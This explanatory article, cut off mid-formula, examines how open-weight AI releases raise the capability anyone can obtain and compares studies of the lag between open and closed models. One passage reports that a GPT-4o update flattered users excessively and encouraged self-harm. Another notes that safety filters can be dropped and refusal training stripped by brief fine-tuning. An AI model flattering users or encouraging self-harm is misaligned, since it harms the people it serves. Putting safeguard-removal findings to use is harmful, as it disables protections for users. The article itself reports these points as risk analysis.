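# How far a single open release advances the AI capability anyone can obtain

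## Open weights and the level of AI anyone can obtain

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama series, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, only through an interface its developer controls. When a developer publishes the parameters of a capable model, everyone with the hardware to run it gains its abilities and can keep them. Similar abilities usually reach the public later by another route, so the effect of a single release is largely how many months earlier people get a capability than they otherwise would.

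### How a model comes to exist

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To find good values for the weights, the developer trains the network by feeding it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is one or more files full of numbers. Moonshot AI's download page for its strongest model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model as having 2.8 trillion weights.

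Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, gives it broad knowledge by exposing it to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training comes next and usually needs less computation. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training can still change a model a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the older Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

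Distillation is a cheaper way to pass on an ability that already exists. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it can spread the best existing model's abilities but cannot by itself exceed them. It also works on closed models, since anyone who pays for them can see their outputs.

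Answering a question with a finished model, which specialists call inference, takes far less computation than training the model did. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free and pays only for inference.

### Access and possession

Most people use AI models without having the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Some companies give more access without fully publishing the weights, either by letting customers fine-tune a model through an API or by sharing the weights with approved researchers only. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the line that matters here is the point at which the public can download the weights.

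*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Governments can use these controls too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a US government letter in 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised of the two models. A foreign customer of a closed model can therefore lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, which cannot happen to someone who has a copy of the weights.

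"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers publish weights while keeping the training data and much of the code private, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Weights also often come with a licence that forbids certain uses. These licences can be hard to enforce, and Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibits.

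### Why nobody can undo a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everyone because every request ran through OpenAI's own systems. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines.

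Copies also spread without a central distributor. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can still remove a file, which deters casual users. A very large model is also more likely to run in a commercial data centre, whose operator can be served with a legal demand. These measures slow the spread and make the model harder to obtain or run, but a determined person who has the file, or knows someone who does, keeps the capability.

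Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are published. Developers of closed models rely partly on separate filters that block harmful requests or answers, but anyone running an open model can leave such filters out. Other safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can remove those. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can defeat even fine-tuning methods meant to resist tampering, within minutes. Keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data works better because the model never learns it. In the institute's joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this approach held up more than ten times better against hostile fine-tuning. A model's contribution to what the public can do is therefore best judged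 by what the model can do after someone has tampered with it, rather than by how it behaves on release.

Finally, the publisher of an open-weight model cannot see how others use it, and may never learn who has modified it or for what purpose. A provider that runs a model on its own servers sees the requests and can spot a customer who is building malware.

### The capability floor and the frontier

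Because an open release is permanent, we can define a capability floor as the best capability that anyone can obtain and keep at a given date, without a provider's permission, for a stated budget. This excludes API access, which the provider can withdraw. The budget matters because running a downloaded model can require expensive hardware. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site ITHome, notes that the K3.1 Pro weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and still 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which makes running them on a single machine with consumer graphics cards nearly impossible. A company that can rent a rack of servers therefore has a higher floor than a hobbyist with a gaming computer.

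For any fixed budget the floor can only rise, and the reason is almost a matter of bookkeeping. Let $R(t)$ be the set of models whose weights are public by date $t$, let $c(m)$ be the capability of model $m$, and let $k(m)$ be the cost of getting and running it. Leaving aside other routes, such as training a model oneself, the floor for budget $b$ is

$$F_b(t) = \max\{\,c(m) : m \in R(t),\ k(m) \le b\,\}.$$

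New releases add members to $R(t)$ and nothing removes them, so its maximum cannot fall. The other routes can raise the floor further but cannot lower it. This assumes that at least one obtainable copy of the best model survives, which seems safe for anything popular, and that running costs do not rise. A severe chip shortage could raise those costs for a while and push some users back to a smaller model, though they would still have the larger model's file when prices came down.

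The frontier is the best capability that any model has shown at a given date. The best closed model sets the closed frontier, and the best open-weight model sets the open frontier. The closed frontier has mostly been ahead in recent years. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as living in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

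Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but at first offered it only through its own apps and API, so for twelve days it was in practice a closed model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that on 4 November the company put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could deploy them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the model a score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models across time. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, 64 days before the weights came out. By 3 December the closed frontier stood at 368, with Claude Fable 5.2. The level anyone could obtain was still the 337 set by the November release, which the closed frontier had reached 93 days earlier.

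The weights of Amazon's Ergo became public on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on this index, which did not raise the floor for anyone able to run K3.1 Pro. It might have raised the floor for someone whose budget covers Ergo but not K3.1 Pro.

A single index hides differences between abilities. Each ability has its own floor, the level anyone can obtain, and its own frontier, and they need not move together. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the typical gap at about four months for general capability in early 2026 and six to seven months for hacking. Raschka adds that laboratories may reach a score well before they show it to anyone.

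### What limits on hardware can reach

Governments that want to slow the spread of advanced AI have mostly tried to restrict access to hardware. Pre-training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so a country or company without them trains fewer and smaller models. The United States has tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China since October 2022, but people disagree about how well this has worked. According to a 2026 commentary in Lawfare, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of escalating restrictions. This is good evidence that the controls failed to preserve a wide lead, but weaker evidence about whether they had any effect, since nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

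Hardware controls may affect future training, but they cannot withdraw weights that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges. Export controls work tolerably well on objects that inspectors can trace, but inspectors cannot trace a file that anyone can copy in an afternoon. A US framework of January 2025, which the government later rescinded, reflected this difference. It restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. Chip controls can still make a published model harder to run, especially one of several terabytes that has to serve thousands of users at once, but they cannot take it away from people who already have enough hardware or can rent it.

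A government that regrets an open release can prepare for the consequences and try to influence the next release before the weights are out, but it cannot lower the level of AI that anyone can now obtain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because a release in one country raises the level available in all of them. The size of each increase therefore matters a great deal. If withholding a model would keep a dangerous capability out of general reach for two years, defenders could use that time to repair software or build up protections. If it would do so for only two weeks, the same restriction would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool for almost no benefit.

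### Two views of a single release

On one view, an open release makes a capability available only slightly sooner than it would have been anyway, because closed rivals already sell it, other laboratories are close to publishing an equivalent, and training gets cheaper every year. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to risk, saying that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

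The other view is that a release near the frontier greatly raises the level of AI anyone can obtain. A provider can refuse or withdraw access to a model it hosts, but publishing the weights lets everyone obtain the model at once, keep it permanently, and build on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes this argument about the most capable systems and concludes that developers should not publish their weights.

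Much of the disagreement is about when the same capability would have become available if the developer had kept the weights private. If that would have happened a month later, the release gave only a small head start, but if it would have taken three years, the release raised the level of AI anyone could obtain for all that time. The delay can differ by model and by user. Nobody can observe it, but one can estimate it from evidence such as how close rival laboratories were and how fast training costs were falling.

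## What to count as months gained, and how to estimate it

The number of months gained is the advance, the time between an open release and the date when a substitute would have been available without it. A substitute is any other way to get and keep an equivalent capability, such as another lab's open release, training one's own model, distillation, theft or a leak. The advance is easy to confuse with other figures people use to describe how much a release matters. The one they quote most often is the lag, which is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of capability and the open release that matches it. Another is the step, which is how much better a release is than the best open-weight model before it.

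Anyone can calculate a lag or a step from a list of scores and dates, but the advance depends on what would have happened without the release.

### Three releases compared

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, and Epoch AI publishes dated scores on it for a long list of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. The index scores give the following figures for three open releases.

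| Open release | Weights public | Lag | Step | Wait until another lab's open model scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 33 days, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 points | 58 days, until Qwen2.5-72B |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 100 days, behind OpenAI's o3 | 3.6 points | 129 days, until DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 229 days, behind OpenAI's o3 | 0.7 points | 57 days, until Kimi K2.5 |

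A longer lag behind closed models does not always mean a longer advance. Llama 3.1 405B came out soon after its closed equivalent, and an open rival matched it within two months. Qwen3's lag was three times as long, and other labs took more than twice as long to match it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had by far the longest lag of the three but was matched soonest, because Alibaba had already published a nearly equal model and Moonshot AI published a better one eight weeks later. The lag depends on how closely open developers follow closed ones, while the advance is short if other open developers are close behind the one that publishes, or if people have some other quick way to get the same thing.

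The last column is only a first guess at the advance. It may be too low, because the labs that caught up could study the release and build on it, and might have taken longer without it. It may also be too high, because a lab with an equivalent nearly ready may hold it back until it can beat the model everyone is already using. The list is also incomplete, since MiniMax-M2, which came out while Qwen3 still led, has no score. And the scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.7-point gain may not be a real improvement.

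The step matters mainly because a release without one has no advance. Usually, the same user can already get an equally good open model. Of 324 open models that *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracked up to June 2026, only 23 beat every earlier open model on a general index. The other 301 may still have helped someone with a smaller computer or a narrower need, but they did not raise the best general score available to a user who could run any model.

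The same confusion can arise with older cases. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives 23 months as the time from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3, an early large language model, to an equally good open model, Meta's OPT-175B. This figure is OPT-175B's lag, and it doesn't measure how long people would have waited for someone else's equivalent if Meta had kept OPT-175B private.

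### The earliest substitute

Suppose the developer keeps its weights private. People then get the capability by whichever other route opens first. Let $T_1$ be the wait for another lab's open release, $T_2$ the wait until the user could train an equivalent, $T_3$ the wait for a leak, and so on, all counted from the day the release would have happened. The advance is

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots).$$

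Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model of release policy on this expression. Commey defines a wait as ending when a particular user can use an adequate substitute for a particular purpose. A model may therefore be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion by itself.

Nobody knows these waits beforehand, so Commey treats them as random. In the simplest version, route $j$ arrives at a constant rate of $r_j$ per year, which means that its chance of arriving in the next week is the same however long people have already waited. If the routes are also independent of each other, their rates add. Writing $R = r_1 + r_2 + \ldots$ for the total, the chance that people are still waiting after $t$ years and the expected wait are

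$$P(T > t) = e^{-Rt}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{R}.$$

Suppose other labs publish open models at least as good as this one at a rate of 6 a year, the user's own training would succeed at 0.4 a year, and leaks occur at 0.1 a year. The total rate is 6.5 a year, so the expected advance is 1/6.5 of a year, or about 1.8 months. The chance that the user would still be waiting after six months is about 4%.

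Now suppose that no lab publishes weights any more. The total falls to 0.5 and the expected advance becomes two years, with a 37% chance of a longer wait. The answer is thirteen times larger only because we changed our assumption about other labs. The model, the user's skill and the odds of a leak are the same in both calculations.

Minor routes, such as leaks, also start to matter once other labs stop publishing. Ignoring leaks then lengthens the expected wait by six months, compared with about one day while those labs are still publishing.

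### What the simple formula leaves out

Rates are rarely constant. The chance that a user could train an equivalent, for example, rises over time as training gets cheaper. In the invented case without open releases, if the total rate starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.5 every year, the expected wait is about 13 months, down from 24 months at a constant rate of 0.5.

A yearly average also ignores planned open releases. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when Moonshot AI launched the model on its API, it promised to release the weights within twelve days. If another lab had published an equally strong open model two days after the launch, that release would have been an advance of about ten days for anyone able to run either model. An estimator who knew of the promise would not have needed an average rate to work this out.

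Independence is the more troublesome assumption, and Commey acknowledges that it rules out common shocks. A ban on publishing weights, a chip shortage or a newly published training method would change several rates at once. Uncertainty about such shocks lengthens the expected wait, sometimes by a lot. Suppose an estimator thinks the total rate is equally likely to be 12 a year or 1 a year, depending on what governments do about open models. The expected wait is one month in the first case and twelve in the second, which averages to 6.5 months. The waits need to be averaged, because averaging the rates first gives 6.5 a year and a wait of 1.8 months, which is much too short.

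The formula is still useful for seeing which assumption most affects the answer. I would not rely much on its exact results, and nobody has yet measured the rates it needs. Commey lists the time different users need to obtain a substitute as one of the quantities still unmeasured.

### Choices to state before estimating

Two people can apply the same formula to the same release and get answers years apart because they are answering different questions. An estimator therefore has to settle a few things first.

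The estimate depends partly on which capability is measured and which test is used to measure it. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds open ones 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers tune them more for the public ones. A public test can therefore make an open release look closer to its closed equivalents than it is.

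The threshold for how good a model must be to count as equivalent can matter even more. Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 2 one day after Llama 3.1 405B came out. It scores 1.5 points lower on Epoch AI's scale, so a user content with that level waited one day for a substitute rather than 58. Lags are just as sensitive to the threshold. Raschka, using a different index, puts Llama 3.1 405B's lag at 71 days instead of 33. That is exactly how long GPT-4o had been out, and GPT-4o scores 0.14 points below Llama on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 is four months if an open model only has to be statistically hard to tell apart from the closed one, and six months if it has to score higher.

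The user and the budget have to be considered together, because hardware limits who can run a model. Commey notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. Users also differ in how else they could get the same capability, since a state may be able to train or steal an equivalent model while an amateur has to wait for the next open release.

Last comes the counterfactual, which has at least three versions:

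- The developer withholds the weights but still publishes its method. Other labs can copy the method, so a substitute may arrive quickly.
- The developer withholds the method as well. Rivals then have to discover it for themselves. If that halved the rates for open releases and own training in the invented case, the expected advance would double, from 1.8 months to about 3.6.
- Every lab stops publishing weights from that date. Models already public stay public, but the main source of substitutes disappears, and the invented case gives two years.

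A developer deciding about its own model needs one of the first two versions, while a government considering a rule for all developers needs the last.

### The procedure

Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a six-step method for judging the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing tools. The analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, then assesses existing risk and defences, and finally states their uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate of months gained can follow a similar order, but compare dates instead of harms.

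1. Write down the capability, threshold, user, budget and counterfactual. Estimators most often leave out the user, and so end up describing a well-funded company while worrying about an amateur.

2. Date the release from the day the public could download the weights. Counting from the announcement is an easy mistake. It would cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 52, and for the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the weights came 264 days after the announcement.

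3. Find the first closed model that reached the threshold, and work out the lag. This shows that the capability was achievable and roughly how long other labs have had to work towards it. The mistake here is to report the lag as the advance.

4. Compare the release with the open models and other tools that the same user already had. If one of them is good enough, the advance is zero and the estimate can stop. Many analysts skip this comparison: the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 2023 study by MIT researchers, who looked at what open models could tell someone trying to make a pandemic pathogen but did not compare it with what was on the internet. When RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI made that comparison for language models, neither found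 a significant advantage over using the internet alone.

5. Estimate when another lab would have published an equivalent. The date of the next comparable release is the natural starting point, but it is wrong to treat that date as fixed, because the release may have sped the other lab up or changed its plans.

6. Estimate when the user could have trained or distilled an equivalent, or obtained a stolen or leaked one. People tend to price this at what the original developer paid, although the cost falls every year.

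7. Allow for what others can add to the model after its release. It is tempting to credit the release with every later improvement, including those that people would have made to an older open model anyway.

8. Repeat the estimate for other kinds of user. An average over all of them can describe nobody, if some could have had a substitute within weeks and others would have waited years.

9. Combine the routes by taking the earliest arrival, and give a range along with the assumptions behind it. The error to avoid is averaging across routes. If another lab would have published in two months and the user could have trained an equivalent in thirty, the advance is two months, not sixteen.

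## Comparing a release with the closed frontier

The usual way to compare an open release with closed models is to give it a score and look back for the first closed model that scored as high. If the weights come out on day $D$ with a score of $s$, and $C(s)$ is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored $s$ or more, the lag is

$$L = D - C(s).$$

On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag runs from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 came out, to 4 November. Raschka repeated the calculation for 3 December and got 93 days. The lag grew only because 29 more days had passed. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Fable 5.1 was still the first closed model to have reached its level.

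The 93-day figure is the age of the open frontier. It rises by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it usually drops, which gives its chart a sawtooth shape. A rise between releases does not mean that closed labs are pulling away. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 in November, but the figure would have reached 93 days without it. A new closed model instead changes the gap in points, which was 31 on 3 December.

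The lag is also imprecise, because closed models' scores rise in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 300 and the next, three months later, scores 340. Two open models released on the same day with scores of 301 and 340 then get the same lag, though one is much better. The lag is probably too short for the weaker one, since a lab that got from 300 to 340 probably had an internal model scoring 301 well before it had one ready to release.

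### What the studies found

Epoch AI has measured the general gap twice with its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index, which resembles item response theory, a technique from exam design for comparing people who took different tests. In a common version of that theory, the expected score of a model with ability $c$ on a benchmark of difficulty $d$ is

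$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all these numbers to a large table of known results makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the units have no meaning beyond that.

The first study, by Epoch AI in October 2025, measured how much later open models reached a given score than closed models did, using the score levels open models had reached since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the headline gave it as three months.

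The second study covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This generous rule is why the average gap is four months rather than six.

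Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger than in the first study. This is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because a four-month gap is well within the first study's interval. The earlier average also includes a period in mid-2024 when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. As of early December 2026, Epoch had not published a newer figure for general capability.

Raschka's series runs from May 2024 to December 2026 and gives a separate lag for each major release. It lists 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures show no obvious trend.

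The comparison of 17 benchmarks that found different gaps on public and private tests does not combine the benchmarks into one index. It divides each benchmark's score range into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each step. This gives about 110 measurements from eight private benchmarks and nine public ones.

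*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) starts with a popular chart of Artificial Analysis's headline Intelligence Index, on which the gap between open and closed models had been shrinking since summer 2024. A straight line through the chart reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the look-back separately on each of 18 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis and found that the average gap had barely changed over time. The predicted date has since passed, and Raschka's figure for the gap on that day was 93 days.

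Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by task length instead of test scores. The research group METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can. The task length of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's straight line is a reason not to count on that, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. The 4.4-month estimate comes from the September edition; the first edition, in July, gave the gap only as 3% of the score.

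| Study | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Dborin, mid-2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
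| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, on release day | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests. Developers can see the questions in a public test, so they can build practice tasks that closely resemble it without copying any of it. Some questions also end up in training data by accident. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese open labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed labs do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But Lambert calls it naive to attribute their results to this alone, since the models perform well in use.

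People who use both open and closed models report that closed models have advantages test scores don't capture. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes closed models as more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

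Private tests can overstate the gap. Some testers keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and faults in the hosting can lower the models' scores. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore be somewhat too high, but it is probably still the better guide for most purposes, because developers have not seen a user's own work either. The Capabilities Index draws on many public tests, and for some older ones it uses scores that developers reported, so its estimate of four months is probably too low.

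The choice of abilities matters almost as much. In Dborin's data, open models went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while the gap grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks. An index that weights coding heavily will show open models catching up, while one that weights it lightly may show them falling behind. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

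Part of the reason is that the tests people care about keep changing, which Lambert says happens every 12 to 18 months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. An open model took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, one took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and another took 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The 4.8-month lag fits that conclusion better than the 6-month lag does, and three eras are very few to base a trend on. But the division into eras does explain why a lag can look short late in an era, when everyone knows how to train for its tests, and long again soon after the next one begins.

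Indexes also change while keeping the same name. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists versions of the Intelligence Index from 1.0 in January 2024 to 5.0.1 in November 2026, with harder tests replacing those that had become too easy. The blogger datamager notes that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the models had improved. Nobody can measure a lag by comparing scores from different versions. According to Globaia, Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5, so a chart going back to 2023 could no longer use the index.

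The Progress Index is meant for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, like Epoch's index. Even scales of this type can give dates months apart for when open models match a closed one. On a scale that datamager built from Artificial Analysis data, open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. On Epoch's scale, that month's strong open model, Kimi K2.5, was still 1.8 points below GPT-5. Its successor, K2.6, passed GPT-5 on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

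Some of the disagreement comes only from averaging. Release-day lags are the low points on the saw-toothed chart. Suppose each new open model is two months behind when it comes out, and a new one comes out every three months. The lag then grows from two months to five before it drops again, so the same data give a lag of two months on release days and an average of 3.5 months over all days. For K3.1 Pro, the release-day lag is 64 days and the average over the 30 days to 3 December is 78.5 days. Raschka and yaroslavvb report release-day lags, while Epoch's May study averages over days.

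All these studies date closed models from their public release, although the developers had them earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out. They also consider a case in which Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5, the closed model that first reached Ergo's level. If that level already existed in February, Ergo was 289 days behind it rather than 175. But open developers also hold models back, so a comparison by training date would have to use training dates for both open and closed models. Public release dates are suitable for measuring when customers got a capability, but they understate how far ahead the leading lab was.

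### The gap at the turn of 2025

The studies conflict most over the winter of 2024 to 2025. In yaroslavvb's chart, the gap was widest then, at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and later narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was narrowest around January 2025 and has grown since.

The 9.8-month lag depends on pairing DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, which is the first closed model at its level on yaroslavvb's chart. In the scores Epoch published in October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 is 5.5 points above Claude 3 Opus. The first closed models to beat DeepSeek-V3 in those scores are o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Measured from that date, the lag is 105 days, or about 3.5 months.

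Epoch's pairing is more believable. yaroslavvb's chart uses a version of the Intelligence Index whose tests are hard enough to separate the best models of mid-2026. Older models get so little right on these tests that a few questions can change their order. yaroslavvb warns of this for models from 2023, and left out Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, because the index ranked it above plainly stronger models. The same noise could easily have put Claude 3 Opus level with DeepSeek-V3.

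It also makes the later narrowing on that chart less certain. *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from June 2026, repeated this kind of look-back with Epoch's index. Its curve differed noticeably from the Artificial Analysis version, which seemed to collapse at the end.

The case that the gap was at its narrowest at the turn of 2025 is stronger than the case that it was at its widest, but still uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a lag of 130 days on Raschka's series, which is not unusually short, and by Epoch's measure the gap had closed completely in mid-2024. The gap at the turn of 2025 was probably neither the widest nor the narrowest, at around four months on the scales best suited to comparing models from different years.

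### Time to prepare

Defenders with access to the closed model can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can obtain an equally capable model that no provider controls. K3.1 Pro's lag in general capability gave them 64 days, or longer if a lab had given them access before the public release. For a particular threat, the lag in the relevant ability matters more. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the lag in hacking is four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

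Past lags are only a rough guide to how much time defenders will have. On 3 December no open model had matched Fable 5.2, so the lag for that level was still unknown. An average of past lags leaves out levels that open models have not yet reached, which may include the abilities that open developers find hardest to copy.

A release's lag behind the closed frontier also doesn't measure how far it advances the capability anyone can obtain. Ergo's lag was 175 days, but K3.1 Pro, a better open model, had already been available for 27 days to anyone able to run it.

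## Comparing a release with models that are already open

Most open releases, like Ergo, come out when a better open model already exists. Yaroslav Bulatov counted 23 exceptions among 324 models, or about 7%. He published the count under the handle yaroslavvb, which a Hugging Face profile links to his name.

### The count of record-setting releases

Bulatov took all the scores from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so the scores for models from 2023 and 2026 come from the same tests.

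A share of 7% does not mean that the open frontier rarely moves. Suppose models had not improved at all over the years and had come out in random order. The $n$th model would then have a chance of $1/n$ of being the best so far, and the expected number of records among 324 models would be

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{324}\approx 6.4.$$

The actual number is more than three times as high, because models did improve. Records are fairly frequent, but so many models come out between them that any given release is unlikely to set one. Some releases have almost no chance, because developers often publish several sizes together, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the smaller ones are seldom the best model available.

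The percentage depends on how many minor models the list includes, since adding a hundred of them would lower it without changing the number of records. The number of records depends on the index, and a case from April 2026 suggests that it could easily change. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tie for first place among open models with 54 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 52. All three had come out the week before, K2.6 on the Monday, so DeepSeek's model almost certainly followed it and, on those scores, set no record. It is still one of Bulatov's 23 records, most likely because the April scores came from a different version of the index.

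Bulatov's rule also counts a record by any margin, so some of the 23 may be on the list because of noise, and some real improvements may have missed it by a point. The count is good evidence that most releases don't advance the general open frontier, but weaker evidence about whether any particular model near the top did.

### Steps by ability and by budget

Each ability has its own floor, so a model that leads on one and trails on the rest needs a separate step for each ability, and for each budget. Interconnects likewise argues against averaging across a set of tests when presenting a model. Let $F_{a,b}$ be the best score on ability $a$ among the open models that a user with budget $b$ can already run. If the user can afford to run the new model $m$, its step is

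$$S_{a,b}(m)=\max\{0,\;c_a(m)-F_{a,b}\},$$

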